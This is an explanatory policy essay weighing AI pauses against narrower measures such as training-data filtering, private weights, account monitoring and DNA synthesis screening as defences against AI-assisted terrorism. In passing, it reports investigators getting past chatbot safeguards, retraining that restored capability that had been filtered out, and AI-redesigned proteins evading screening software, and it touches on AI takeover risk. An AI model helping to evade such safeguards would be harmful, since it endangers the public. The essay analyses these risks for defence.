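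MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because efficiency gains would otherwise weaken the limit. As an illustration, if better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today, four times what GPT-4 used.

Employees of leading AI companies asked for much less in an open letter in July 2026. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these tools would be for slowing down if it ever became necessary. Someone could therefore sign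 the letter and still oppose a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

On September 12 Amodei called for a slowdown in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised evaluators similar access, and that Musk wrote "Dario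 is right".

| Proposal | What would stop, and for whom | For how long | Enforcement | Place of terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4, at all labs | At least six months | Voluntary at first, then a government moratorium | Absent |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Work on superintelligence, everywhere | Until scientists and the public are satisfied | None described | Absent by name; "national security risks" could include it |
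| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research, in every member country | Until superintelligence can be developed safely | Chip tracking and inspections | A supporting reason |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No period | Tools still to be developed | The main reason is automated AI research |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Nothing stops, but frontier models improve more slowly, first in democracies | No fixed period | Outside evaluators, then laws and agreements | One risk on a list |

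### The place of terrorism in the arguments

The 2023 open letter warned about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. MIRI's researchers mention misuse by malicious actors, but they put human extinction from AI first. The employees' letter opens with leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* describes easy access to biological weapons as the threat that worries Amodei most. Yet both his reasons for slowing AI development concern control, which fits his view that misuse depends mainly on safeguards.

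The reason for a halt matters because people design it around the danger they have in mind. The 2025 statement, for example, calls for a ban on superintelligence. A model that could coach a novice through making a virus would be far below that level, so developers could build it without breaking the ban. Proposals about control also tend to cover models that companies use only internally, which terrorists could not reach unless somebody stole them. Many biological design tools need less computing than the training cap in MIRI's treaty, so the cap would not stop them.

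AI Futures Project defines pacing as influencing when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a given level of ability. To address the terrorist threat, pacing has to cover models that can give an attacker useful help, and the jurisdiction has to include whoever publishes open weights. MIRI's proposed treaty would come closest because it would cover developers in every member country.

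In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of GovAI proposed a scheme whose timing would suit the terrorist threat better. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work. Other developers would be told the result and pause related work too, until adequate precautions were in place. A halt gives defenders the most time if it begins just after a capability appears, as the timetables for different halts showed. The scheme still depends on tests that catch the danger and on open-weight developers taking part.

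### How slowing down could reduce the threat

Someone can still support one of these proposals because of terrorism, whatever its original purpose. A general slowdown would delay new models that may well give terrorists more help. Models from 2026 already avoid several of the mistakes that misled the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. Delay would be most valuable if today's models can't quite coach a novice, and less valuable if they already can or if the real obstacle is a lack of hands-on laboratory practice.

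Delay would also give defenders time. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use for that time. Governments work more slowly than AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of government with the speed of AI progress, pointing out that AI could hardly program at all four years earlier but now does most of the programming at the leading companies.

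The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling stronger ones. A pause could still have helped biological defence that year, because nobody needed a better model to start screening DNA orders or stockpiling masks. But governments didn't need a pause to do those things either, and the United States has since missed its own deadline on screening. If officials used a year's delay as they have used the last few years, it would postpone the danger without reducing it.

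A halt also avoids relying on safeguards, which GAO's investigators got past on all four platforms they tried. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (Michael Dickens, 2026) points out that developers have to close every gap, because a determined user needs to find only one. Dickens adds that even if the leading developer succeeded, at least one competitor would probably fail.

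If ten developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of making their models safe from misuse, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35 percent. A halt also works only if all ten obey it, but inspectors could probably detect a huge training run more easily than a gap in a model's misuse filter.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a world where anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, but the scientists who discovered nuclear fission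 had no control over that.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve serious coordination problems between states.
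- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. The average epidemic in Righetti's central estimates kills 2.5 million, so a model that helped a lone attacker cause one would not be a black ball in this sense. An AI that helped terrorists design something much worse than any natural virus might qualify.

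Bostrom thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he is sceptical of restricting technology as a general remedy. He argues that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting one dangerous technology is more feasible but still hard, because a single country or laboratory can carry on developing it. He recommends what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

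He sees this as a way to gain time. Against a weapon that any individual could make, he thinks only extremely effective policing would give lasting protection, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that records what they do. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output, and he discusses the danger of tyranny at length. Citing his hypothesis in favour of a general halt to AI therefore leaves out part of his view. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, he argues that on many assumptions people alive today would do best if developers moved quickly and then paused briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

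### The objections to a halt

Critics point out that a halt would leave existing models in use. It would therefore not end the kind of help that Boko Haram's former members described. MIRI's draft would deliberately preserve access to current applications. Its supporters can reply that they are trying to stop later, more dangerous models, and that the laboratory trials leave open the possibility that the worst biological help is yet to come. That reply is sound for capabilities nobody has built. But people can also improve an existing open-weight model for a narrow purpose with far less computing than the draft would ban, so the danger from current models could grow during a halt.

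Rivals might also continue, openly or in secret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American developers who increasingly think they may soon have to slow down, but each would lose too much by doing so alone. States have the same problem. Supporters of a slowdown reply that frontier models need vast data centres of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and that the United States can slow its rivals by denying them those chips. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills aimed at preserving that lead.

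For terrorism, though, the rivals that matter most are those that publish their models. A secret military project could be extremely dangerous in a war, but terrorists would gain nothing from it unless somebody leaked or stole the weights. A foreign company that kept releasing open-weight models could defeat the purpose of a halt without catching up with the leaders. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so Amodei's second step, an agreement among companies in democracies, would hardly affect them. Chip controls might do more, because they would slow those companies directly.

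A halt would also delay medicine and security tools. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but a delay could cause many deaths even if he is far too optimistic. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a 12-month halt delayed by a year treatments that would have prevented one in 1,000 of those deaths, about 60,000 more people would die. By Righetti's median estimates, delaying an AI that helped with both laboratory work and attack planning would save about 12,000 lives, or very roughly 48,000 using averages instead of medians. On these numbers, terrorism alone would not justify the halt.

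However, a halt might not delay medicine much, because new drugs would still need trials, factories and hospitals, and scientists could keep using existing models. If the treatments in the example came only a month later, deaths from the delay would fall to 5,000, and the halt would save more people than that. The comparison depends heavily on how much medical progress comes from the newest AI, which nobody has measured well. It also assumes that, without the halt, the AI would have passed both of Righetti's tests.

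The remaining objection is that enforcing a halt would concentrate power. MIRI's researchers concede that their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the company that is winning the race and preparing to go public should help set the pace.

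Karpf's complaint is an argument for public control of any slowdown, whereas Palihapitiya's is against the slowdown itself. How much power governments would need to enforce a halt depends mostly on how long it lasts. For a year or two, inspectors could enforce it by watching a small number of enormous data centres. Over decades, better chips and methods would put dangerous training within reach of many more people, unless governments also policed research, as MIRI proposes. A short halt would therefore be much less intrusive than a permanent one, but it would only postpone the threat.

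### Whether faster AI would protect people sooner

Some people see the biological threat as a reason to build superintelligence quickly, so that, under human control, it can protect everyone from engineered plagues. Dickens thinks this would be a poor way to reduce biological risk, because AI models would speed up science in general even if they refused every dangerous request. He doubts that anyone could advance biology while keeping only the dangerous parts unknown.

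Dickens expects that without AI, humanity would probably learn how to make a pathogen capable of killing everyone within the next hundred years. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, people will have that knowledge by 2036, and governments will have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred. He thinks AI could remove the danger completely only if it controlled what everyone can do with biology. Reaching that point soon would shorten the dangerous period but leave little time to make sure that people could still control the AI. On his account, the futures with the least biological risk therefore have the most risk of an AI takeover.

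His argument is about extinction, which is much harder to cause than a terrorist attack with a known virus. It is also only an argument against speeding AI up, so someone could accept all of it and still want AI to develop at its present pace rather than halt.

The strongest argument against slowing AI is that the danger depends on how long people are exposed to it, as well as on how soon it begins. If only a future discovery can protect them, faster research would also bring that discovery sooner. A commenter on Dickens's essay objected that Dickens assumes AI will accelerate biology but not the means of managing biology's dangers. Another comment cited computer security, where an AI can find flaws and defenders with even a small head start can fix them.

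An example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that at today's pace, scientists would learn how to make a new pathogen in 40 years, and that any defence takes ten years to build and distribute once designed. Now suppose that AI makes all research ten times faster but does not shorten those ten years.

| When scientists would design the defence, at today's pace | Years of exposure at today's pace | Years of exposure with faster AI |
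|---|---|---|
| 20 years after the pathogen becomes possible | 30 | 12 |
| 5 years before the pathogen becomes possible | 5 | 9.5 |

Faster AI development shortens the period of vulnerability when defences still have to be discovered, but lengthens it when they are waiting on factories, stockpiles and laws. Many of the main defences against known viruses have already been designed, including DNA screening, protective masks and cleaner indoor air. That supports Dickens, at least for the threat terrorists are most likely to pose soon. The opposing case is much stronger for a wholly new pathogen, because a drug that worked on many viruses would require new discoveries. Comparing COVID-19 to computer security also supports Dickens, because a software company can send out a fix overnight but a government cannot vaccinate a country that quickly.

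Another reader questioned the choice between accelerating AI and not accelerating it. Developers could steer AI towards defence, for instance by gathering data and training models to monitor biological hazards, while holding back elsewhere. The reader thought this would gain a lot of time, though not unlimited time. This resembles Bostrom's selective approach and seems more promising than relying on the overall speed of AI development to favour defenders.

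Another comment accused people who make the biological argument of using it mainly to get AI banned for other reasons, on the grounds that they rarely name the countermeasures they need time to finish. Whatever their motives, anyone who wants a halt in order to strengthen defences should be able to list those defences and say roughly how long each would take.

### Denying AI to terrorists while states compete

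In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond to much the same threat with a different policy, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists while states continue to develop it. Their plan combines the controls on chips, weights and model behaviour that Toner criticised with deterrence between the great powers and measures to improve competitiveness, such as making more AI chips domestically.

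"Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is a form of deterrence between states. If one state made an aggressive attempt to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from such an attempt. These threats would limit AI development, but they are aimed at the most extreme projects. A model that could do no more than coach a terrorist would probably not provoke sabotage.

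The three reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They base their approach on nuclear weapons policy, in which governments that kept their own arsenals and competed fiercely still cooperated to keep uranium and plutonium from terrorists.

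The nuclear comparison rightly suggests that rivals can share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists, but it fits less well with how AI spreads. Governments can lock up uranium, but once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing. Because open models are only months behind the frontier, the strategy could work for long only if governments stopped developers from publishing dangerous models. The US government has encouraged open-weight models and Chinese companies keep releasing them, so states would have to agree on that restriction even while competing in other areas.

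The choice between this strategy and a halt depends largely on whether governments can keep a dangerous capability from terrorists once someone has built it. If they can, terrorism gives them little reason to stop building. If they can't, terrorists will eventually get the capabilities that competition between states produces, and slowing that competition would at least delay this. People who share the same view of what terrorists might do with AI can therefore still disagree about whether to slow its development.

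### The political response in September 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising things he said would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but worried about losing the lead, and proposed one big meeting with the industry.

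Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the companies whose leaders wanted to slow down build most of the frontier models the United States is using in its race with China. Trump's answer was about that race. It has some force against a slowdown by American companies alone, but it does not address the terrorist threat, because a country can lead in AI while terrorists use models that others have published.

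David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology and was the White House's AI chief until March, replied more specifically, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they should do so without asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, one of the evaluators Amodei had suggested.

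Sacks had a point about the waiver. A company does not need permission to slow its own work, and competitors who agree to limit what they produce can harm their customers, which is why antitrust law exists. But his reply does not solve the problem Axios described: each company might be willing to slow down if the others did. A halt by Anthropic and OpenAI alone could also leave defenders with less warning.

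Product liability is also a poor protection against mass killing. Victims might struggle to prove that the model was at fault and contributed to a criminal's attack. Even if they won, the damages could be far more than any AI company could pay. At the value per life that Righetti uses, an epidemic killing 2.5 million people would cause about $22 trillion of harm. The threat of being sued should make a company more careful, but once the damages are enough to bankrupt it, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for a related reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. From December 9, 2026, European Union rules will make liability stricter by treating software as a product, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

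Three days after his reply was reported, Sacks was portraying the alarm as a political ploy by the major companies. He suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off much of the public debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Companies do stand to gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, but suspicion of their motives has little bearing on the terrorist threat, because some of the most important evidence about it comes from outside the industry, including from GAO's investigators and Juelich's interviews in Nigeria.

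By the end of the month, the administration had settled on voluntary commitments, which it called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei said the accord advocated steps across the industry similar to his outside evaluators. Evaluators inside American companies might well find out sooner that a new model could help terrorists, but they could do nothing about a similar model that a company elsewhere had already published.

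## Comparing a slowdown with narrower restrictions

To carry out an attack with AI's help, a terrorist needs a capable model, useful answers from it, the materials for a weapon and a target with weak defences. Slowing or halting AI development affects only the first, by delaying stronger models. Narrower measures can limit the knowledge a model contains, who may use it, what its users can buy and how much harm an attack does.

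### Removing dangerous material from training data

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, so a user who removes the model's refusals gains much less. This makes filtering one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model's weights are published. In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained small language models without text about biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as others on unrelated subjects, and they withstood far more retraining on the missing material than models with other safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the conversation, so filtering does less against an attacker who already has the right documents.

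Filtering has worked less well for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, which predicts and generates genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers retrained the model on such viruses, giving it a modest ability in the area its developers had tried to exclude. Filtering out these viruses also makes models less useful to scientists who design vaccines against them.

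In the best-documented commercial case, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights by early November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 percent and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

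The removal therefore reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. But it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which matters more when an attack has several stages. If an attacker had to complete five such tasks in a row, the chance of success would fall from 61 to 35 percent. With K3, it would have been less than 0.5 percent. The filter reduced the danger from the new model, but left it far more dangerous than K3, the model it replaced.

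An open-weight model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. By that measure, anyone who wanted the ability Moonshot had removed could get about half of it by downloading DeepSeek's model.

Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Its K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Making a virus depends more on specialised knowledge that few other tasks require, so a similar filter might remove more of the danger in biology. A filter against conventional attacks would probably remove less of the danger, since much of the help Boko Haram wanted was ordinary.

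### Keeping weights private and secure

Chan and colleagues call control over access the most important layer of protection, because safeguards such as monitoring work only while the developer controls the model. The evidence for withholding model weights therefore mostly concerns the safeguards developers lose by publishing them, and nobody has measured how many attacks withholding them prevents.

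Restricting the release of model weights would burden people who have good reasons to run a model themselves. A hospital may not want to send patient records to an outside company, and academics often need to examine or modify a model's weights. Small companies would also depend more on a few large suppliers.

A rule about frontier models would also miss many biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source. The survey found no relationship between how open a tool was and how easily someone could misuse it, which suggests that developers have mostly based decisions about openness on things other than the risk of misuse.

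Withholding one company's weights achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model within a few months. Governments can at least examine the rival's model before its weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of a joint British and American test of the model's hacking ability. Early tests like this can warn defenders, but neither government could have ordered Moonshot, a Chinese company, to keep the weights private.

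Private weights also have to be protected from theft. In 2024, RAND counted 38 ways of attacking a company's weights and judged that no company could yet keep out the most capable states. Ordinary good security would probably stop terrorists, so stronger security matters mainly against states and criminal gangs whose stolen copies might leak. Stronger security barely affects customers, although it may slow researchers inside the company. It doesn't help with weights that a company has chosen to publish.

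### Limiting who can use a model, and watching how

A company can offer a dangerous function only to people whose identity and work it has checked, instead of withholding it from everyone. Anthropic held back public release of its Mythos Preview model in the spring of 2026 because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

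In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Defense One (2026) reports that the public got the model in July, so the limit lasted only a few weeks. That may be enough time to fix urgent software flaws, but not to prepare for a biological attack.

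The drawbacks became clear the same month, when a separate government ban led Anthropic to suspend access to some of its most capable AI. More than a hundred technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying the ban set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

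Those complaints are weaker in biology. Every organisation with a computer network needs help finding its security flaws, so a limit on hacking ability affects an enormous number of defenders. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and most of them work for universities, companies or public laboratories that can vouch for them. But vetting would not stop an insider like Bruce Ivins, who sent the anthrax letters and would have passed almost any check of his credentials.

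For everyone else, companies can monitor accounts, as Brobst proposes for conventional attacks. But plotters are so rare that even an excellent monitor would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people use chatbots and 1,000 of them are planning attacks. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people.

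Companies could review those million conversations, but they could not sensibly report them all to the police. Closer monitoring also reduces privacy for people who ask about an illness, a crime novel or their own violent thoughts. The case for closer monitoring rests mostly on individual failures, such as OpenAI's decision not to contact police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Nobody has published figures on how many attacks monitoring has stopped. A banned user can open another account or switch to a downloaded model, which no company can monitor.

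### Synthesis screening

A novice with excellent advice still needs biological material. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. Such screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a frontier model, an old open-weight model or a textbook. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected compulsory screening, together with strong model safeguards, to remove most of the risk that AI would add.

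Direct tests have had more mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe research showing that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software did not reliably recognise them. The researchers told the software's makers, who updated it, and detection improved substantially. The software will probably need further updates as design tools improve, because much of it checks whether a sequence resembles known threats rather than what the sequence does.

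Most customers would notice little more than an identity check and perhaps a delay. Some companies worry about revealing confidential designs, but a system called SecureDNA can check an order without disclosing either the order or the list of threats.

Screening DNA orders has several gaps. Some suppliers do it poorly or not at all, and each sees only its own orders, so none can spot a suspicious pattern spread across several companies. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, and those machines would need built-in screening. An attacker who takes a pathogen from nature or a laboratory doesn't need to order DNA. Screening also has no effect on bombs, guns or chemical weapons.

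On June 4, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined executives from companies that make synthetic DNA in a letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). NSCEB (2026), a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. Investigators could use the records to trace a weapon after an attack, which might deter an attacker who expects to survive.

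AI companies have an interest in asking for rules on another industry, since a law that made weapons harder to build would ease some of the pressure to restrict their own models. But some DNA makers, which would bear the costs, signed too. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* explains that many suppliers already screen voluntarily and that the signatories want uniform rules. Under a voluntary system, suppliers that screen pay for checks their competitors can skip.

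The letter also drew signatures from people who disagree about AI. Quartz (2026) lists Amodei and Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, among its signatories. Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) also lists Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that controlling access to AI can be society's main defence. They could agree on screening because it makes sense on almost any view of how much AI helps would-be attackers. Even if AI hardly helps them at all, screening would still hinder the few who already have the skill.

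Congress has been slow to require gene synthesis screening. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was introduced in 2023 and lapsed at the end of that Congress. In June 2026 there was still no general federal requirement to screen, and NSCEB said bipartisan legislation in both chambers was still taking shape after advances in May. On June 24, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) warned the White House that some suppliers might not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. Any screening bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will also lapse.

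An American law would also leave foreign suppliers free to sell to customers elsewhere. The United States could require its own laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would give foreign companies a reason to screen even without a treaty.

### Public health and physical defences

Other defences reduce the harm if every earlier measure fails. Against a contagious disease, these include early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, and drugs and vaccines. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* proposes work on several of them. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". This commitment is far larger than the $10 million that Congress offered the American AI Safety Institute in 2024, although it covers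 much more than terrorism.

The eradication of smallpox is good evidence that such defences can work. Health workers found cases, vaccinated the people around them and ended natural transmission in 1977. However, they already had a vaccine, and smallpox patients were easy to recognise. COVID-19 was much harder to contain. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but the disease had already killed about 1.5 million people according to official counts.

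Physical protection does more against conventional attacks. After 9/11 airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and no terrorist has since flown a hijacked airliner into a building. Passenger screening and passengers' greater willingness to fight back probably helped too. But the doors also allowed a Germanwings co-pilot to lock the captain out in 2015 and deliberately crash the plane, killing 150 people. Vehicle barriers and spare equipment for the electrical grid carry fewer such risks, but governments can't protect every crowded place.

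AI is also creating new things to protect. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. Without restricting AI development, a government could require power companies to keep manual controls. This could reduce the damage from an attack on the grid, including the kind that GAO's investigators planned with public chatbots.

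These defences do not reduce anyone's access to AI, but they do cost money. Much of it is spent preparing for emergencies that may never come, and governments tend to cut such spending once a crisis has passed.

### Pausing a single line of research

Scientists or governments can also stop one dangerous kind of research while the rest continues, which restricts more than the measures above but less than a general halt. They have done this twice with viruses, and the United States reportedly tried something similar with AI in 2026.

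| Case | What stopped | How long | What changed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 moratorium, 2012 | Experiments that could help bird flu spread between mammals | A year, although the researchers first planned 60 days | The US government wrote rules for reviewing dangerous experiments | Other influenza research |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | New federal money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years and two months | Officials had to review each such project before funding it | Foreign and privately funded work |
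| NSA request, 2026 | Reportedly, cryptography research at AI companies | Unclear | The government urged a faster move to new encryption | Training of general AI models |

Two teams had made forms of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, and governments were arguing over whether journals should publish the details. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to the first pause on such work, which was voluntary. Journals published both studies in mid-2012, while the pause was still in force. The pause prevented new experiments, but the knowledge that had caused the alarm still spread. Similarly, a halt to AI training would leave published weights in circulation.

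The second pause followed accidents at federal laboratories. It affected 21 projects at first, and officials later exempted ten of them. The government took more than three years to agree on a replacement system for this small group of projects, and President Trump paused funding for dangerous experiments of this kind again in May 2025. Nobody can show that either of the first two pauses prevented an outbreak. Their clearest result was new rules for reviewing research.

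Both pauses were far easier than a halt on general AI would be. The scientists were few enough to know one another, they needed specialised laboratories, and many depended on public money, which a government can withhold. AI companies mostly use private money and compete for customers. The researchers could also describe the experiments they were stopping, whereas training that makes a general model better at programming and foreign languages usually makes it better at biology too.

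The third case is closer to AI but harder to establish. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a newspaper account that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the administration made the request after companies reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA has since pushed back on reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

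In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Officials mainly feared that China might steal the work, rather than terrorism. The episode is still relevant because the government reportedly tried to stop one use of frontier models without stopping the models themselves. It could act quietly because only about three companies were involved. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. Such arrangements are quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether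 they work or whether officials apply them fairly.

A comparable pause to reduce the risk of biological terrorism might cover training biological models on viruses that infect humans, or letting AI agents run virology experiments without supervision. It would delay some vaccine research but leave most AI work unaffected. Because so many biological tools are open-source, the pause would need support from academic scientists in many countries. The 2012 moratorium suggests that scientists can sometimes organise such a pause themselves.

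In December 2024, scientists called for a pre-emptive moratorium on creating mirror life. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Chan and colleagues report that nobody has made such an organism and that scientists think it might take decades. If the moratorium holds, there will be no finished experiment to publish. AI could shorten the time available, since experts expect it to help overcome some of the technical obstacles.

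### The case for resilience and the reply

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, should become central to how society manages AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, training models to behave well and keeping them from dangerous people cannot be enough, because somebody will eventually have a capable model without safeguards.

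The three also think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had already taken this view, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, both AI executives and many of their fiercest critics pay too much attention to what models can do and too little to the obstacles between a model and its effects. The three say that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

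The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and of most novices in Active Site's trial support much of this. Open-weight models also trail the frontier by only months, so a measure that works no matter which model an attacker has will stay useful longer than one that depends on keeping a particular model private.

However, defences may arrive too late. If institutions change slowly, so will those that stockpile masks, inspect DNA suppliers and approve vaccines. A security specialist quoted by Bloomberg Government warned of a "closing window" to build resilience before attackers make full use of frontier AI. The specialist was objecting to a restriction on access that would have left defenders with weaker tools, but the concern about timing applies equally to biology.

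Kapoor and colleagues could answer that attackers also face delays. A terrorist must still find a laboratory, practise for months and avoid arrest. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI removes the attackers' obstacles faster than governments can build defences. The answer may differ between threats, since a hacker can use a new model on the day it appears but someone trying to make a virus probably can't.

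The response to the discoveries in cryptography shows that a specific warning can speed defenders up. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems to stronger encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. But both are rich companies with excellent engineers, and the OpenAI Foundation expects organisations with fewer resources to have a much harder time. The stronger encryption also already existed, whereas a drug or vaccine for a new pathogen might not exist yet.

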